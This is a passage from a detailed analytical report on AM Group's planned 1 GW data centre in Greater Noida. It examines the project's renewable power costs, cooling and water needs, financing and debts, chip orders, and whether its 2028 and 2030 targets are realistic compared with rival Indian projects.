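| SECI, 1 GW round the clock, August 2026 | 5.25–5.26 |
| SECI, assured supply at peak times | 6.27–6.28 |

The Noida price comes from *Indian utility's 300 MW round-the-clock renewables tender* (2026), and the Rajasthan study comes from *Solar and storage can supply round-the-clock power* (Das, 2026). The sources for the two SECI auctions are PV Tech's *SECI awards 1GW RTC tender at tariffs of INR 5.25-5.26/kWh* and Construction World's *Serentica, ACME, AMPIN And Adyant Win SECI FDRE Peak Supply Tender*.

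The August auction is the closest match to AM Group's plan, because SECI wanted renewable power as dependable as a coal plant's. Even so, the price covers only 90% availability, according to ANI's *SECI RTC Bid at Rs 5.25/Unit* (2026). The last 10%, or 876 hours a year, is the most expensive part to supply from wind and sun. Competition also pushed the price down sharply from the 6.70 to 6.99 rupees that several companies first bid, according to SECI's *1000 MW FDRE-RTC Power Supply from ISTS-connected RE Power Projects in India* (2026).

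A rough calculation gives almost the same price. Greenko's winning storage bid in July was 1.349 crore rupees per megawatt per year for eight hours. If a customer used the full eight hours every day:

$$\frac{13{,}490{,}000 \text{ rupees}}{8 \times 365 \text{ MWh}} \approx 4{,}620 \text{ rupees per MWh} = 4.62 \text{ rupees per unit}$$

CARE Ratings reports that new wind and solar power sells for under 3 rupees. If half the supply went through storage, that would add about 2.3 rupees to the average, bringing it to about 5.3 rupees.

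PV Tech converts the 5.25 rupees to 5.5 US cents. Foxconn estimates that electricity for a gigawatt costs $1.3 billion a year, which implies 11 to 15 cents a unit, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. AM Group's claim is plausible against that benchmark, even after grid charges and losses. However, its Indian competitors can buy at the same auction prices, so AM Group would need power for less than 5.25 rupees to have an advantage over them. Greenko's costs are not obviously lower. It pays 4.84 rupees a unit for power from the 13.5 MW wind plant at Pinnapuram, before any storage, though one small plant selling within its own group is weak evidence.

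Cheap power also matters less than the company's phrase "electrons to tokens" suggests. At 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, 8.76 TWh costs about $480 million a year, which is about 6% of Epoch AI's $8.5 billion estimate for owning and running a gigawatt of data centre capacity for a year. Cutting the price by one cent per kilowatt-hour would save $88 million a year, or about 1% of that estimate.

### The case for owning the plants

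AM Group argues that it can offer the lowest costs by designing power generation, cooling, chips and software together. The argument has some merit, because a company that controls its own power plants keeps the profit an outside developer would earn and doesn't depend on a supplier's timetable. It can also shift some flexible computing work to sunny or windy hours. Greenko brings relevant experience, and its July bid was the lowest in the storage auction.

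Indian law adds another incentive by exempting users of "captive" power plants from the surcharge that compensates distributors for lost subsidies. Under rules from 2005, a plant is captive if its users own at least 26% of it and take at least 51% of its output.

But AM Group does not own Greenko. According to CARE Ratings, the Singaporean fund GIC holds 58% of Greenko's parent company, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority 15% and the Japanese firm Orix 2%. AM Group's founders hold the other 25% through their own companies. Greenko's other shareholders have no reason to sell power to the founders' data centre below the market price. AM AI Labs would probably have to invest in new plants itself to claim captive status and "owned" power.

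At Gandhi Sagar's cost per unit of storage, enough storage for one night (14 GWh) would cost about $1.7 billion, and enough for three bad days (48 GWh) about $5.9 billion, almost a quarter of the data centre's budget. The wind and solar plants would cost extra, and Greenko is already heavily in debt. Few companies would spend billions on storage that they fully used only a few times a year. Buying ordinary grid power on those days would be far cheaper, but it would mean giving up the strict "24/7" claim.

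Pumped storage also faces competition from batteries. According to ICRA, bids for battery storage have fallen from 10.84 lakh rupees per megawatt per month in SECI's first tender, in 2022, to as low as 2 to 3 lakh with a subsidy. For a typical two-hour battery, the lower bids equal 12 to 18 lakh a year per megawatt-hour of storage, compared with about 17 lakh in Greenko's July bid for pumped storage. ICRA doubts that such low battery bids are viable. If they are, AM Group could put batteries beside the data centre, where they would also cover short grid failures, instead of waiting for reservoirs in other states.

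### Cooling in a hot climate

AM Group has said it will use liquid cooling, which is almost unavoidable for racks like NVIDIA's. Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. Removing 227 kW of heat from a single Rubin rack, with the coolant warming by 10 °C, takes about 5.4 litres of water a second or almost 19 cubic metres of air a second.

The liquid flows through metal plates pressed against the chips and picks up their heat. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a second loop of water, which carries it outside. The main options for releasing it there are dry coolers, which use fans and work like a car radiator; cooling towers, which evaporate water; and chillers, which work like a refrigerator and use the most electricity.

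A dry cooler can only bring water down to a few degrees above the air temperature. NVIDIA designed its Rubin racks to accept water at up to 45 °C, so dry coolers could cool them for most of the year. In May and June, however, afternoon temperatures around Greater Noida regularly pass 40 °C and sometimes reach 45 °C. The site would then need chillers or evaporative cooling to remove at least part of the heat. Storage machines and other air-cooled equipment need cooler conditions and would rely on chillers for more of the year.

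The centre's PUE would therefore rise and fall with the weather. Suppose it averages 1.2 over the year but reaches 1.4 on the hottest afternoons. A centre with 1 GW of IT load would use 10.5 TWh a year, but its grid connection would have to deliver 1.4 GW at the peak. If the connection were limited to 1 GW, the operator would have to cut computing to about 714 MW on those afternoons. Solar plants produce well at that time of day. Warm, humid monsoon nights are harder to manage because evaporation works poorly in damp air and solar plants produce nothing, though the monsoon is also India's windiest season.

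### Water

Liquid cooling does not necessarily use much water. The loops that run past the chips are closed, so the same liquid goes round for years. A centre consumes water mainly when it evaporates it outside to get rid of the heat. Evaporating a kilogram removes about 2.4 million joules, so a centre that got rid of a full gigawatt of heat in this way would need:

$$\frac{10^9 \text{ joules per second}}{2.4 \times 10^6 \text{ joules per kg}} \approx 417 \text{ kg per second} \approx 36 \text{ million litres a day}$$

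This much water would supply about 267,000 people at 135 litres per person a day, a common planning standard for Indian cities. Over a year it comes to 13 million cubic metres. Cooling towers need additional water because operators have to drain some regularly to stop salts building up.

Dry cooling would avoid nearly all of this water use but need more electricity. If it added 0.1 to the PUE, a centre with 1 GW of IT load would use another 0.88 TWh a year, costing about $48 million. A mixed design could evaporate water only in the hottest weather, and would use about 1.5 million cubic metres a year if it did so for 1,000 hours.

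AM Group did not choose between these designs or name a water source in either announcement. Groundwater would be risky for a design that relied on evaporation, because the centre would need the most water in the dry months before the monsoon. Using treated sewage from the surrounding cities would take less water from wells and canals, but someone would have to build treatment works and pipes to the site.

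## Who would pay for it and who would use it

As of early December 2026, AM Group had not said who would provide the $25 billion for Greater Noida, and no investor, lender or customer for the site was publicly known. Few companies could fund a project this large alone, so developers usually put in part of the money and borrow the rest. Lenders want to know who will rent the computers.

### How companies finance a data centre

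The owners normally set up a separate company for the project. They put in equity, which earns a return only after the lenders are paid, and the company borrows the rest against its future income. Bankers call this project finance. In its purest form, lenders can seize the project if it fails but can't ask the owners for more money.

Greenko's small wind plant at Pinnapuram is an example in miniature. CARE Ratings reports a loan of 75 crore rupees that runs until 2040, with three rupees of debt for every rupee of equity and a 25-year contract for the electricity. The loan terms also set a minimum for the debt service coverage ratio:

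$$\text{DSCR} = \frac{\text{cash left after running costs}}{\text{interest and repayments due}}$$

The ratio must stay at or above 1.10, and CARE Ratings projects that it will exceed 1.2. The plant is rated A because a larger Greenko company has guaranteed its loan. Without that formal guarantee, it would be rated only BBB+, even with a 25-year contract and a parent company that is likely to help it.

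Chips are worse security than wind turbines because they lose most of their value within a few years, so lenders want their money back sooner. If AM Group borrowed three-quarters of the $25 billion at an illustrative 9% and repaid it in equal instalments, its payments would be about $2.3 billion a year over 15 years or $4.8 billion a year over five. If lenders required cash flow of 1.2 times debt payments (a DSCR of 1.2), the five-year loan would require $5.8 billion a year after running costs. In practice, the building could have a longer loan than the chips.

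Some lenders accept the chips as security and can sell them if the borrower stops paying. But a borrower is most likely to stop paying when demand for computing is weak, which is also when used chips sell for the least. The customer contract is therefore usually the more valuable security. Lenders prefer a financially strong customer that has agreed to pay for the whole term of the loan, whether or not it uses the chips.

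Large loans for data centres are available in Asia. Hsiao (2026), in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*, reported that seven banks had agreed in October to provide another $3.67 billion for DayOne's data centres in Malaysia.

AM Group has disclosed no equity, project loan, chip-backed loan or customer contract for the Uttar Pradesh data centre. Its president, Mahesh Kolli, has described the funding of the wider AI business only in general terms, telling Bloomberg in August that the group would use a mix of debt and equity (Taipei Times, 2026). *印度AI公司订购9000台英伟达Vera Rubin，成为亚洲首批买家之一* (张), a fuller account of the interview, adds that some of the money could come from the group's own balance sheet and that the group has experience of selling bonds. Kolli also said that the business turns spending into cash quickly. This may be true of chips that go into a finished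 building, but the Greater Noida data centre would need years of construction first.

### Greenko's debts

The founders' best-documented asset is their share of Greenko. In the year to March 2025, Greenko had income of 5,612 crore rupees (about $660 million), according to CARE Ratings. Its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or EBITDA, were 4,063 crore ($480 million), but its profit was only 66 crore ($8 million). Its debt had grown in a year from $5.26 billion to $7.37 billion, or 15.3 times EBITDA, according to *GIC-Backed Greenko Energy Mandates Nomura to Place INR 6B Debt*, by the credit news service Octus. Greenko's cash earnings were just enough to pay the interest.

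These figures may make Greenko look weaker than it will turn out to be, because it borrowed for pumped storage plants that were not yet earning money. The rating agency Fitch expected debt to fall from more than 12 times EBITDA in the year to March 2026 to below 8 times a year later. But according to the bond-trading platform BondbloX, Fitch also cut Greenko's rating to BB-, citing weak project execution. Greenko was late finishing Pinnapuram and rebuilding a 1.2 GW hydropower plant in Sikkim. Moody's cut its rating to Ba3, the equivalent level, three steps below investment grade. BondbloX reported that Moody's rating would have been two steps lower without the support Moody's expects from Greenko's majority owner, GIC.

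Greenko can still borrow. It raised $1.03 billion from private lenders in 2025, according to Octus' *India Private Credit Deals and Rankings FY25* (2026). After the Fitch downgrade, one of its bonds still traded slightly above face value, with a yield just under 7%. Fitch also expected Indian renewable energy companies to have little trouble refinancing their dollar bonds, according to GreenTech Lead's *Fitch Ratings*. But Greenko sought another 6 billion rupees ($68 million) at a much higher rate, about 16%, and its founders would personally guarantee that debt.

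### The founders' own loan

In mid-2025 the founders' company AM Green Power agreed to buy 17.5% of Greenko from Orix for $1.28 billion. Bloomberg's *Orix to Sell $1.3 Billion Stake in Greenko to Founders* (2025) reported that Orix agreed to put about $731 million into AM Green's Luxembourg parent through convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares. Joshi's *ORIX Re-Enters Deal to Transfer 17.5% Stake in Greenko Energy* (2025) reported that the founders were borrowing $660 million, $550 million of it for Orix and the rest to refinance an older debt. The $550 million and the $731 million add up almost exactly to the price of the shares, so most or all of Orix's investment probably went straight back to Orix instead of funding AM Green's projects.

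The $660 million loan was for two years at 14%, with no interest due until the end. If the interest compounds once a year, the final bill is:

$$660 \times 1.14^2 \approx \$858 \text{ million}$$

The law firm Linklaters, which advised the investors, confirmed that the notes in the financing fall due in 2027. They are secured by a 25% stake in Greenko, essentially everything the founders own in it. Orix also negotiated the right to sell the founders its last 2.5% of Greenko for $180 million from about mid-2027, and $130 million of the convertible notes about six months later. The founders could therefore have to pay nearly $1.2 billion by early 2028, unless they have already repaid or refinanced some of it.

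They planned to raise this money by selling new shares in AM Green, so investors who bought those shares would be paying off old debts before they financed any data centre. According to Joshi, lenders were already worried in 2025 about Greenko's debts and about how the founders would repay the loan, and the founders raised the interest rate from 12% to 14% after two prospective lenders dropped out.

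### How this compares with $25 billion

At Orix's price, all of Greenko's shares are worth about $7.3 billion and the founders' one-quarter stake is worth $1.8 billion. The table compares the group's known resources and commitments with the Greater Noida budget, using January 2026 exchange rates for the planned projects.

| Amount | US dollars | Share of $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Greenko's EBITDA, year to March 2025 | $0.48 billion | 2% |
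| Money Greenko's shareholders had promised but not yet paid in, late 2025 | $0.63 billion | 2.5% |
| Founders' stake in Greenko, before their loan | $1.8 billion | 7% |
| Equity for Greater Noida if lenders provided 75% | $6.25 billion | 25% |
| Greenko's debt, March 2025 | $7.37 billion | 29% |
| Greenko's seven planned storage and renewable projects | $9.3 billion | 37% |

The data centre would cost about 1.7 times as much as all of Greenko, including its debts. If the founders sold their whole stake at Orix's price and repaid the loan with interest, they would have a little under $1 billion left, about a sixth of the equity they would need.

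The founders also cannot spend Greenko's money freely. OXMIQ Labs called AM Group the "parent of Greenko" in its March announcement, but the founders hold only 25% of Greenko, while GIC holds 58%. Greenko also has its own building programme to finance, and shareholders usually provide about a quarter of its investment, according to Construction World's *Greenko Founders in India to Raise $800 Mn for Orix Stake Purchase*. The founders' share of that contribution would be nearly $600 million for the seven planned projects.

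Most of the equity for Greater Noida would therefore have to come from outside investors. GIC is an obvious candidate because it owns most of Greenko and part of AM Green Ammonia, but it has not publicly joined the data centre project. The founders have a long record of persuading large investors to back them, but they built Greenko over nearly two decades, and AM Group wants to spend several times Greenko's value in about four years.

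### Hyderabad, Malaysia and Visakhapatnam

In March 2026 Uttar Pradesh was still central to the group's AI plans. OXMIQ Labs described a goal of 2 GW by 2030, starting with the 1 GW there. It said the first phase was "in active execution" and would have capacity online by the end of 2027. AM Group had no reported land allotment, so "execution" most likely meant design and planning. Specific projects would depend on "definitive agreements", according to the announcement.

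All the firm steps since then have been elsewhere. On 22 August Andhra Pradesh approved AM AI Factory's 512 MW centre at the village of Amanam, near Visakhapatnam. The state gave the company two years and four months to build it, until December 2028, according to Business Standard. It also promised help with power infrastructure and a water supply. If the company belongs to AM Group, as its name suggests, the group has a government order with a site, capacity and deadline for Visakhapatnam but nothing comparable for Greater Noida.

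Three days later AM Intelligence announced its order for 9,000 Rubin GPUs, for delivery to Hyderabad in the first quarter of 2027. Entrepreneur India described the order as "firm and binding", so the company is obliged to buy, unlike the parties to the Davos memorandum. The deposit and the penalty for cancelling are not public.

In October the company placed two more binding orders, for 20,000 GPUs in total. AM Intelligence said the GPUs would go to Malaysia and India in the second quarter of 2027 and use about 70 MW, but did not say how many each country would get. It also plans to add 300 MW within 15 months, or by about January 2028, for more than $20 billion, and described this capacity as still in development.

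Including the $6 billion it has committed to the first 100 MW, AM Intelligence would spend more than $26 billion on 400 MW, which is more than the whole Greater Noida budget. If lenders provided three-quarters of the money for both the 400 MW and Greater Noida, the group and its partners would need about $13 billion of equity.

Higher chip prices could raise the project's cost. In August, some of NVIDIA's largest customers heard that servers shipping in early 2027, including Rubin systems, would cost over 15% more in many cases, according to another Taipei Times report. AM Intelligence has not said whether its orders fix the price. Its October budget came after that report and may already include an increase.

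### Whether the effort has moved

AM Intelligence did not mention Uttar Pradesh in its August or October announcement. It named Hyderabad as its first site and listed India, Malaysia, the United States and Europe, including Finland, as locations for the others. One of the October orders is for a site in India that it did not identify. This is very unlikely to be the land in Greater Noida, because the chips should arrive by June 2027 and AM Group would have to get the land, put up a building and connect the power before then. The site could be a rented building in the Noida area.

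The orders can be read as a sign that the group has moved on from the Uttar Pradesh project. Hyderabad and Malaysia have chips on order, Visakhapatnam has a state approval, and the group cannot spend the same money in Uttar Pradesh. AM Intelligence says its current 400 MW of projects will be ready in stages through 2027 and early 2028. It would probably have named Greater Noida among them if the group still expected to open the first part of that site by the end of 2027, as OXMIQ Labs announced in March.

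But the orders could also be the first steps of the same plan. A new operator has good reason to start with 30 MW before attempting a gigawatt, and a working site with a paying customer would make it easier to borrow for the next one. AM Group's January timetable put the first capacity at Greater Noida in 2028, so the company did not need to order chips for the site in 2026. AM Intelligence still describes its business much as AM Group described the Uttar Pradesh centre in January, including the promise of wider access to chips for Indian developers.

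The group has most likely put sites that can open sooner ahead of Greater Noida without giving up the project. Nothing public suggests that it has withdrawn, and keeping a letter of intent alive probably costs it little. Starting elsewhere is sensible, but it doesn't reserve any money or chips for Uttar Pradesh.

### Whether the two gigawatts are the same

AM Intelligence's 1 GW goal cannot include the whole Uttar Pradesh project, because the project is itself 1 GW and would leave no capacity for Hyderabad or Malaysia. The goal could include part of it, such as the first 350 MW, but the company has not said so.

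AM Intelligence says its 1 GW of "Compute-as-a-Service", in which it rents out computing power, is part of a larger programme of 5 GW of "powered" data centres in India, the United States and Europe. "Powered" suggests buildings with electricity and cooling, where some customers would install their own chips. The 5 GW is large enough to include the whole Greater Noida data centre. Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin System* gives 2030 as the target date, the same as for the Uttar Pradesh centre.

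If Greater Noida is part of the 5 GW but mostly outside the 1 GW, the group would be a landlord for much of the site. This would bring the cost closer to $25 billion, but AM Group said in February that it planned to own everything from the power plants to the software. As a landlord, it would also need a few very large tenants.

### Selling hours and selling tokens

AM Group wants to sell computing in two ways. With "AI Pods as a Service", a customer rents a group of GPUs and decides what to run on them. With "Tokens as a Service", AM Group runs an AI model itself and charges by the token.

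Yotta's deal with NVIDIA gives a rough price for renting. NVIDIA agreed to use half of Yotta's 20,736 GPUs for four years, according to PTI, in a contract that Yotta valued at more than $1 billion:

$$\frac{\$1 \text{ billion}}{10{,}368 \times 4 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours}} \approx \$2.75 \text{ per GPU-hour}$$

Over four years this would roughly cover Yotta's investment in those GPUs, but not the cost of running them. AM Intelligence is spending about $207,000 per GPU, so it would have to charge about $5.90 an hour to recover that over four years. Customers may accept this price, since NVIDIA rates Rubin as several times faster than Yotta's chips at running AI models. Some of the $207,000 pays for buildings and cooling that will outlast the first chips.

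Selling tokens can earn more than renting out GPUs, but the income is less predictable. As an illustration, a GPU producing 1,000 tokens a second at $2 per million would bring in $7.20 an hour at full use, though real speeds and prices vary enormously between models. If customers used only 30% of its capacity, it would bring in $2.16 an hour, less than the rental price in Yotta's contract, while most of the costs would stay the same. Prices per token can also fall quickly when faster chips arrive. Because of this uncertainty, a bank would much rather lend against a four-year rental contract.

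Kolli told Bloomberg that a US company had bought AM Intelligence's initial capacity but that a non-disclosure agreement prevented him from naming it, Business Standard reported. Free Press Journal links the purchase to Hyderabad. If the buyer has taken all 9,000 GPUs and agreed to cover their cost in four years, the contract would be worth about $1.9 billion. Neither the length of the contract nor the amount the buyer must pay if it stops using the chips is public.

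The claim is believable. Kolli said customers were "hunting desperately" for capacity, and there is independent evidence of demand in the region. *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement for computing at two sites in Malaysia. But Hyderabad's 30 MW is 3% of what AM Group wants to build in Greater Noida, and a contract for one site gives lenders no security at another. Filling a gigawatt would take either several dozen customers of that size or one of the largest AI companies, which can build their own data centres.

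### Delay over undersea cables

Kolli puts the delay for US companies using computers in India at about 300 milliseconds, presumably for the round trip. This is realistic because light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a 20,000 km route takes 200 milliseconds there and back, and the equipment along the way adds more. Another 1,400 km of cable between Mumbai, on the coast, and Greater Noida would add only about 14 milliseconds to the round trip.

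The delay hardly matters for training a model, because the GPUs exchange data with each other inside the building. It is tolerable in a written chat, where the user waits an extra third of a second for the first word and the rest follows at normal speed, but more awkward in spoken conversation. The delay could be a bigger problem for AI agents, since an agent that sends 100 requests in a row to a computer in the United States would lose 30 seconds.

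Indian customers would not have this problem, and Greater Noida is next to Delhi. OXMIQ Labs described India as "emerging" as the second-largest market for AI use, though as AM Group's adviser it has an interest in saying so. Indian users often pay less than American ones, so heavy use does not guarantee enough revenue to repay any dollar loans. If AM Group earned rupees, a fall in the rupee would also make those loans harder to repay.

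### US export rules

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited sales of advanced AI chips, including NVIDIA's, to most countries. Its cap on sales to India would have been the most obvious obstacle to a site there with 500,000 chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, that it was scrapping the rule. The US government still controls exports of advanced chips and can change the rules at short notice.

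By November 2026 the concern was Malaysia, where US restrictions could hurt data centres, particularly those that depend on Chinese customers, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). AM Intelligence has 20,000 GPUs on order, an unknown share of them for Malaysia, and neither of its announcements mentioned export licences. An American customer would make Washington less worried about the Uttar Pradesh site, but Kolli linked his US buyer to the first capacity, in Hyderabad.

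A curb limited to Malaysia could even help Uttar Pradesh if the group moved some of its chips to India. The larger risk for Greater Noida is that AM Group would buy most of its chips between 2028 and 2030, under rules that nobody can predict now. Lenders may want a US licence or a way out of the purchase before they commit billions.

### The fall in AI shares

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Star reported in November that the data centre industry in Malaysia, where AM Intelligence plans to install some of its chips, also faced questions about financing and returns.

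The fall in share prices would affect AM Group mainly through its plan to sell shares in AM Green. When listed AI companies become cheaper, private investors also expect to pay less, so the founders would have to sell more of the company to raise the same amount. They may have little choice about timing because their $660 million loan is due in 2027, just after AM Intelligence's chips should arrive. If they could not repay it, the lenders could sell the founders' stake in Greenko, though GIC and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority would have the right to make the first offer.

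A cloud company under pressure to cut spending could also delay renting more capacity, though it would probably keep paying for what it had already rented. Such a delay would hurt Greater Noida, which still needs its first customer, more than Hyderabad, if Hyderabad's contract is as firm as Kolli suggests.

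## Whether the 2028 and 2030 dates are realistic

AM Group wants 350 MW at Greater Noida in 2028 and the full gigawatt by 2030. India had about 1.9 GW of data centre capacity in the financial year that ended in March 2026, according to *India data centre opportunity* (2026) by the consulting firm KPMG. KPMG expects developers to add about 4.5 GW over the next five years.

| Compared with | First 350 MW | Full 1 GW |
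|---|---|---|
| India's capacity in March 2026, 1.9 GW | 18% | 53% |
| Expected additions over five years, 4.5 GW | 8% | 22% |
| Both together, 6.4 GW | 5% | 16% |

India's data centre capacity grew by 400 MW in the latest year on KPMG's chart, though the firm also gives the increase as "500+ MW". By either figure, the first phase of AM Group's project would add most of a year's national growth at a single site. The group has yet to open its first large data centre.

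Forecasts of India's data centre capacity at the end of the decade vary widely. KPMG projects 7 to 7.5 GW by 2030, more than the pipeline it reports would deliver. The rating agency CareEdge expects about 4 GW by March 2030, according to Realty & More's *India’s Data Center Capacity Set to Quadruple to 4 GW by 2030* (2026), and AM Group's gigawatt would be a quarter of that. ICRA was more cautious in *India’s digital backbone to strengthen with Rs. 90,000-crore data centre impetus* (2025), expecting developers to need seven to ten years to deliver a pipeline of 3.0 to 3.5 GW, or 300 to 500 MW a year in total. ICRA wrote this before several of the largest AI projects appeared, so its annual figure may now be too low.

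### What developers have finished near Noida

The state counted 133 MW under its old policy, and STT GDC's new building in Noida adds 22 MW, for a total of about 155 MW. AM Group's first phase would be more than twice as large, although the total leaves out any centres that never joined the scheme.

STT GDC broke ground in Noida in June 2021 on a first phase of 18 MW, which it expected to finish within a year, according to IREI's *STT GDC India breaks ground on one of the largest data centers* (2021). Capacity Media's *ST Telemedia GDC starts building $150m Indian data centre* reported that the full site would reach 35 MW on five acres. NOI2, the building STT GDC opened in November 2026, may be the second half of that plan. If it is, and if the first phase was built at its planned size, the site reached 40 MW in almost five and a half years. That is slightly more than STT GDC promised, but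 about a ninth of what AM Group wants to open first. STT GDC plans roughly 200 MW across the whole Delhi region, Makhana Mornings reported.

Yotta has built faster, but it has opened less of what it promised. Yotta (2022) said it finished D1, its first building in Greater Noida, in a "record time" of 20 months. D1 opened on 31 October 2022 with 28.8 MW of IT load, and the company laid the foundation stones for D2 and D3 the same day. It planned six buildings and 160 MW on the 20-acre site. Invest UP (2022) put the park's power at "more than 250 MW", which presumably includes cooling.

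Yotta said in February 2026 that D2, with 60 MW, would go live by August, almost four years after the foundation ceremony, and would house most of the company's new Blackwell GPUs. By early December, no report of the opening could be found. D1 alone provides 18% of the campus's 160 MW, and D2 would raise that to 56%.

Yotta also signed a memorandum with Uttar Pradesh at the D1 opening, pledging 39,000 crore rupees over five to seven years, including equipment that its customers buy. In August 2026 it was preparing to order 50,000 Rubin GPUs for about $7.5 billion (roughly 70,000 crore rupees), its chief executive told Business Standard. The chips are for D4, a 120 MW building that he placed in Delhi, though its number suggests it is probably on the Greater Noida campus. Yotta could therefore exceed its pledge with a single chip order without completing the buildings it promised, so megawatts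 are a better measure of progress than rupees.

The Yotta order is uncertain. At AM Intelligence's planned density, 50,000 Rubin GPUs would need about 165 MW, so D4 looks too small for them, even without the 45,000 older GPUs in the same deal. Yotta plans to raise up to $1.5 billion by selling shares in early 2027, but it wants the money to repay debt, according to Business Standard's *Yotta planning to launch IPO in Q4FY27* (2026).

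ICRA reported in 2026 that another large operator, the Japanese company NTT, was still developing the first 22.4 MW of a planned 52.8 MW campus in Greater Noida. Experienced companies in this area have therefore been opening 20 to 60 MW at a time.

### Other very large Indian projects

AM Group has several rivals of similar size. Business Standard's *Adani firm gets approval for ₹1.04 trillion Odisha data centre park* (2026) covers the conglomerate Adani's plans, and Indian Infrastructure reported on a project by another conglomerate, Reliance. Another rival is HyperVault, a subsidiary of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) that has partnered with the American investment firm TPG. The details of HyperVault's campus are less reliable than the rest because they come from a small technology news site (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad*).

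| Project | Size | Stage | Land | Money, in lakh crore rupees | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM Group, Greater Noida | 1 GW | Letter of intent, February 2026 | 289 acres offered | 2.27 planned, no backer named | 350 MW in 2028, the rest by 2030 |
| Reliance, Vizianagaram, Andhra Pradesh | "Giga-scale" | State has approved land and incentives | Over 800 acres | 1.08 planned | None reported |
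| Adani, Naraj, Odisha | 1 GW | State approval, September 2026 | About 250 acres earmarked | 1.04 planned | None reported |
| HyperVault, Hyderabad | 1 GW | Announced September 2026 | 264 acres | Up to 0.70 planned, of which up to 0.18 committed | Inauguration on 2 June 2028 |

The land column shows that Adani and HyperVault each plan a gigawatt on less than the 289 acres YEIDA has offered AM Group, so that land is probably enough for the whole project and not only its first 350 MW.

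HyperVault's target of 2 June 2028 is the most comparable date, and HyperVault has named investors, while AM Group has not. But the chief minister of Telangana chose that date because it is the anniversary of the state's founding, and HyperVault will build in phases as customers sign up, so it could hold an inauguration that day with a small part of the gigawatt running. Adani has set no date for Odisha, though it has more experience than AM Group, as it operates one data centre in Chennai and is building others in three cities.

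Business Standard called Adani's $15 billion project with Google in Visakhapatnam the largest data centre project announced in India, and Reliance's the largest by an Indian conglomerate, though AM Group's $25 billion plan would be larger than both. The reporter may have forgotten the Davos memorandum or may not have counted it as a project, so the omission is only a hint about how seriously the industry takes it.

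The best Indian evidence that AM Group's pace is possible comes from CtrlS, a data centre operator based in Hyderabad. ICRA expects its capacity to grow from 150 MW in the year to March 2026 to between 950 and 1,000 MW by March 2029, an increase of at least 800 MW in three years. However, CtrlS has two advantages that AM Group lacks in Greater Noida: it already runs data centres, and a hyperscaler has leased all of its large new capacity in advance.

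### How American companies built faster

The fastest-built large AI sites are in the United States. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up 100,000 GPUs in Memphis, Tennessee, which it said took 122 days. The developer Crusoe broke ground in June 2024 on a campus in Abilene, Texas, that it planned to expand to 1.2 GW. OpenAI was running its first workloads there by September 2025, about 15 months later.

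Each company built faster at only some steps. xAI moved into an empty factory, so it avoided most of the construction, and it used portable gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. Crusoe started on open land, but it also added gas turbines and had a very large customer lined up early. Both sites opened in stages, with the first chips running while builders worked on the rest.

AM Group could also open in stages and perhaps secure an early customer, but it has no empty factory on its plots, and using gas turbines would conflict with its promise of carbon-free power at every hour. It could run turbines for a year or two and switch to renewables later, but the first capacity would then not be carbon-free as announced. Batteries could not replace the turbines, because they need a source of electricity to charge from.

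### Waiting for chips, transformers and builders

Chips currently have the shortest wait of the major items. The wait is four to seven months for AM Intelligence's August order, going by the delivery date in Free Press Journal, and about six to eight months for its October orders. When Yotta was preparing its order, it expected the GPUs to arrive between March and June 2027, roughly six to ten months later, and planned to have them working about two months after delivery.

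Those waits may be longer for a much larger order. At AM Intelligence's ratio of GPUs to power, 350 MW would require about 100,000 GPUs, twice the size of Yotta's Rubin order. Amazon alone plans to deploy another two million NVIDIA GPUs in 2027 and 2028, according to Business Standard. NVIDIA sent its first large shipments of Rubin to the biggest cloud companies.

The choice of chip also affects the building long before the chips arrive. KPMG's model of an AI data centre has racks of up to 150 kW, but a Rubin rack can draw 227 kW and its successor should draw 600 kW. AM Group would have to choose its racks before its engineers could finish the floors, power lines and cooling pipes. If it designed for Rubin and then bought the newer racks, it might have to rebuild part of the site before opening.

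Transformers are a bigger problem. A data centre of this size takes power at high voltage and needs large transformers to lower it. KPMG calls the transformer shortage a key constraint on construction timelines but doesn't give a waiting time. In many countries, buyers have recently waited two years or more for the largest units. India makes most of its own transformers, which should help, but Indian factories must also supply the lines and substations for the country's new solar and wind plants.

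The grid connection depends on more than those transformers. Data centre operators in India often pay for part of the new substation and lines outside their sites, according to KPMG, so AM Group could spend money to speed up that work. It would be harder for the company to speed up the land purchases and official approvals for a new line, or YEIDA's work on the unserviced Sector 8D.

Builders could be scarce too. KPMG reports that three companies dominate data centre construction in India and that the country imports almost all of its liquid cooling equipment. If AM Group, Adani, HyperVault, Reliance and CtrlS all build between 2027 and 2030, they will compete for the same contractors and imported parts. Contractors would probably prefer a client that already has land and money.

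### Counting back from the end of 2028

The table works backwards from 31 December 2028, assuming AM Group wants 350 MW doing paid work by then. Each date is the end of a month. The fast case uses the shortest local times: Yotta's 20 months to build D1, its planned two months to get chips working, and a seven-month wait for the chips. The slower case allows 28 months for construction, the time Andhra Pradesh gave AM AI Factory to build 512 MW in Visakhapatnam. The times for the grid and the building permits are rough planning assumptions.

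| Step | Time before the step that depends on it | Latest date, fast case | Latest date, slower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building finished, power on, chips delivered | 2 or 4 months | October 2028 | August 2028 |
| Chip order, with money for the chips | 7 or 12 months | March 2028 | August 2027 |
| Grid agreement and transformer orders | 18 or 30 months | April 2027 | February 2026 |
| Construction starts, with money for the building | 20 or 28 months | February 2027 | April 2026 |
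| Possession of the land | 2 or 6 months | December 2026 | October 2025 |
| Allotment letter from YEIDA | 5 months | July 2026 | May 2025 |

Under the slower assumptions, AM Group would have needed the land three months before it signed the memorandum in Davos. Even under the faster assumptions, it needed an allotment letter by July 2026, and none was publicly known by early December.

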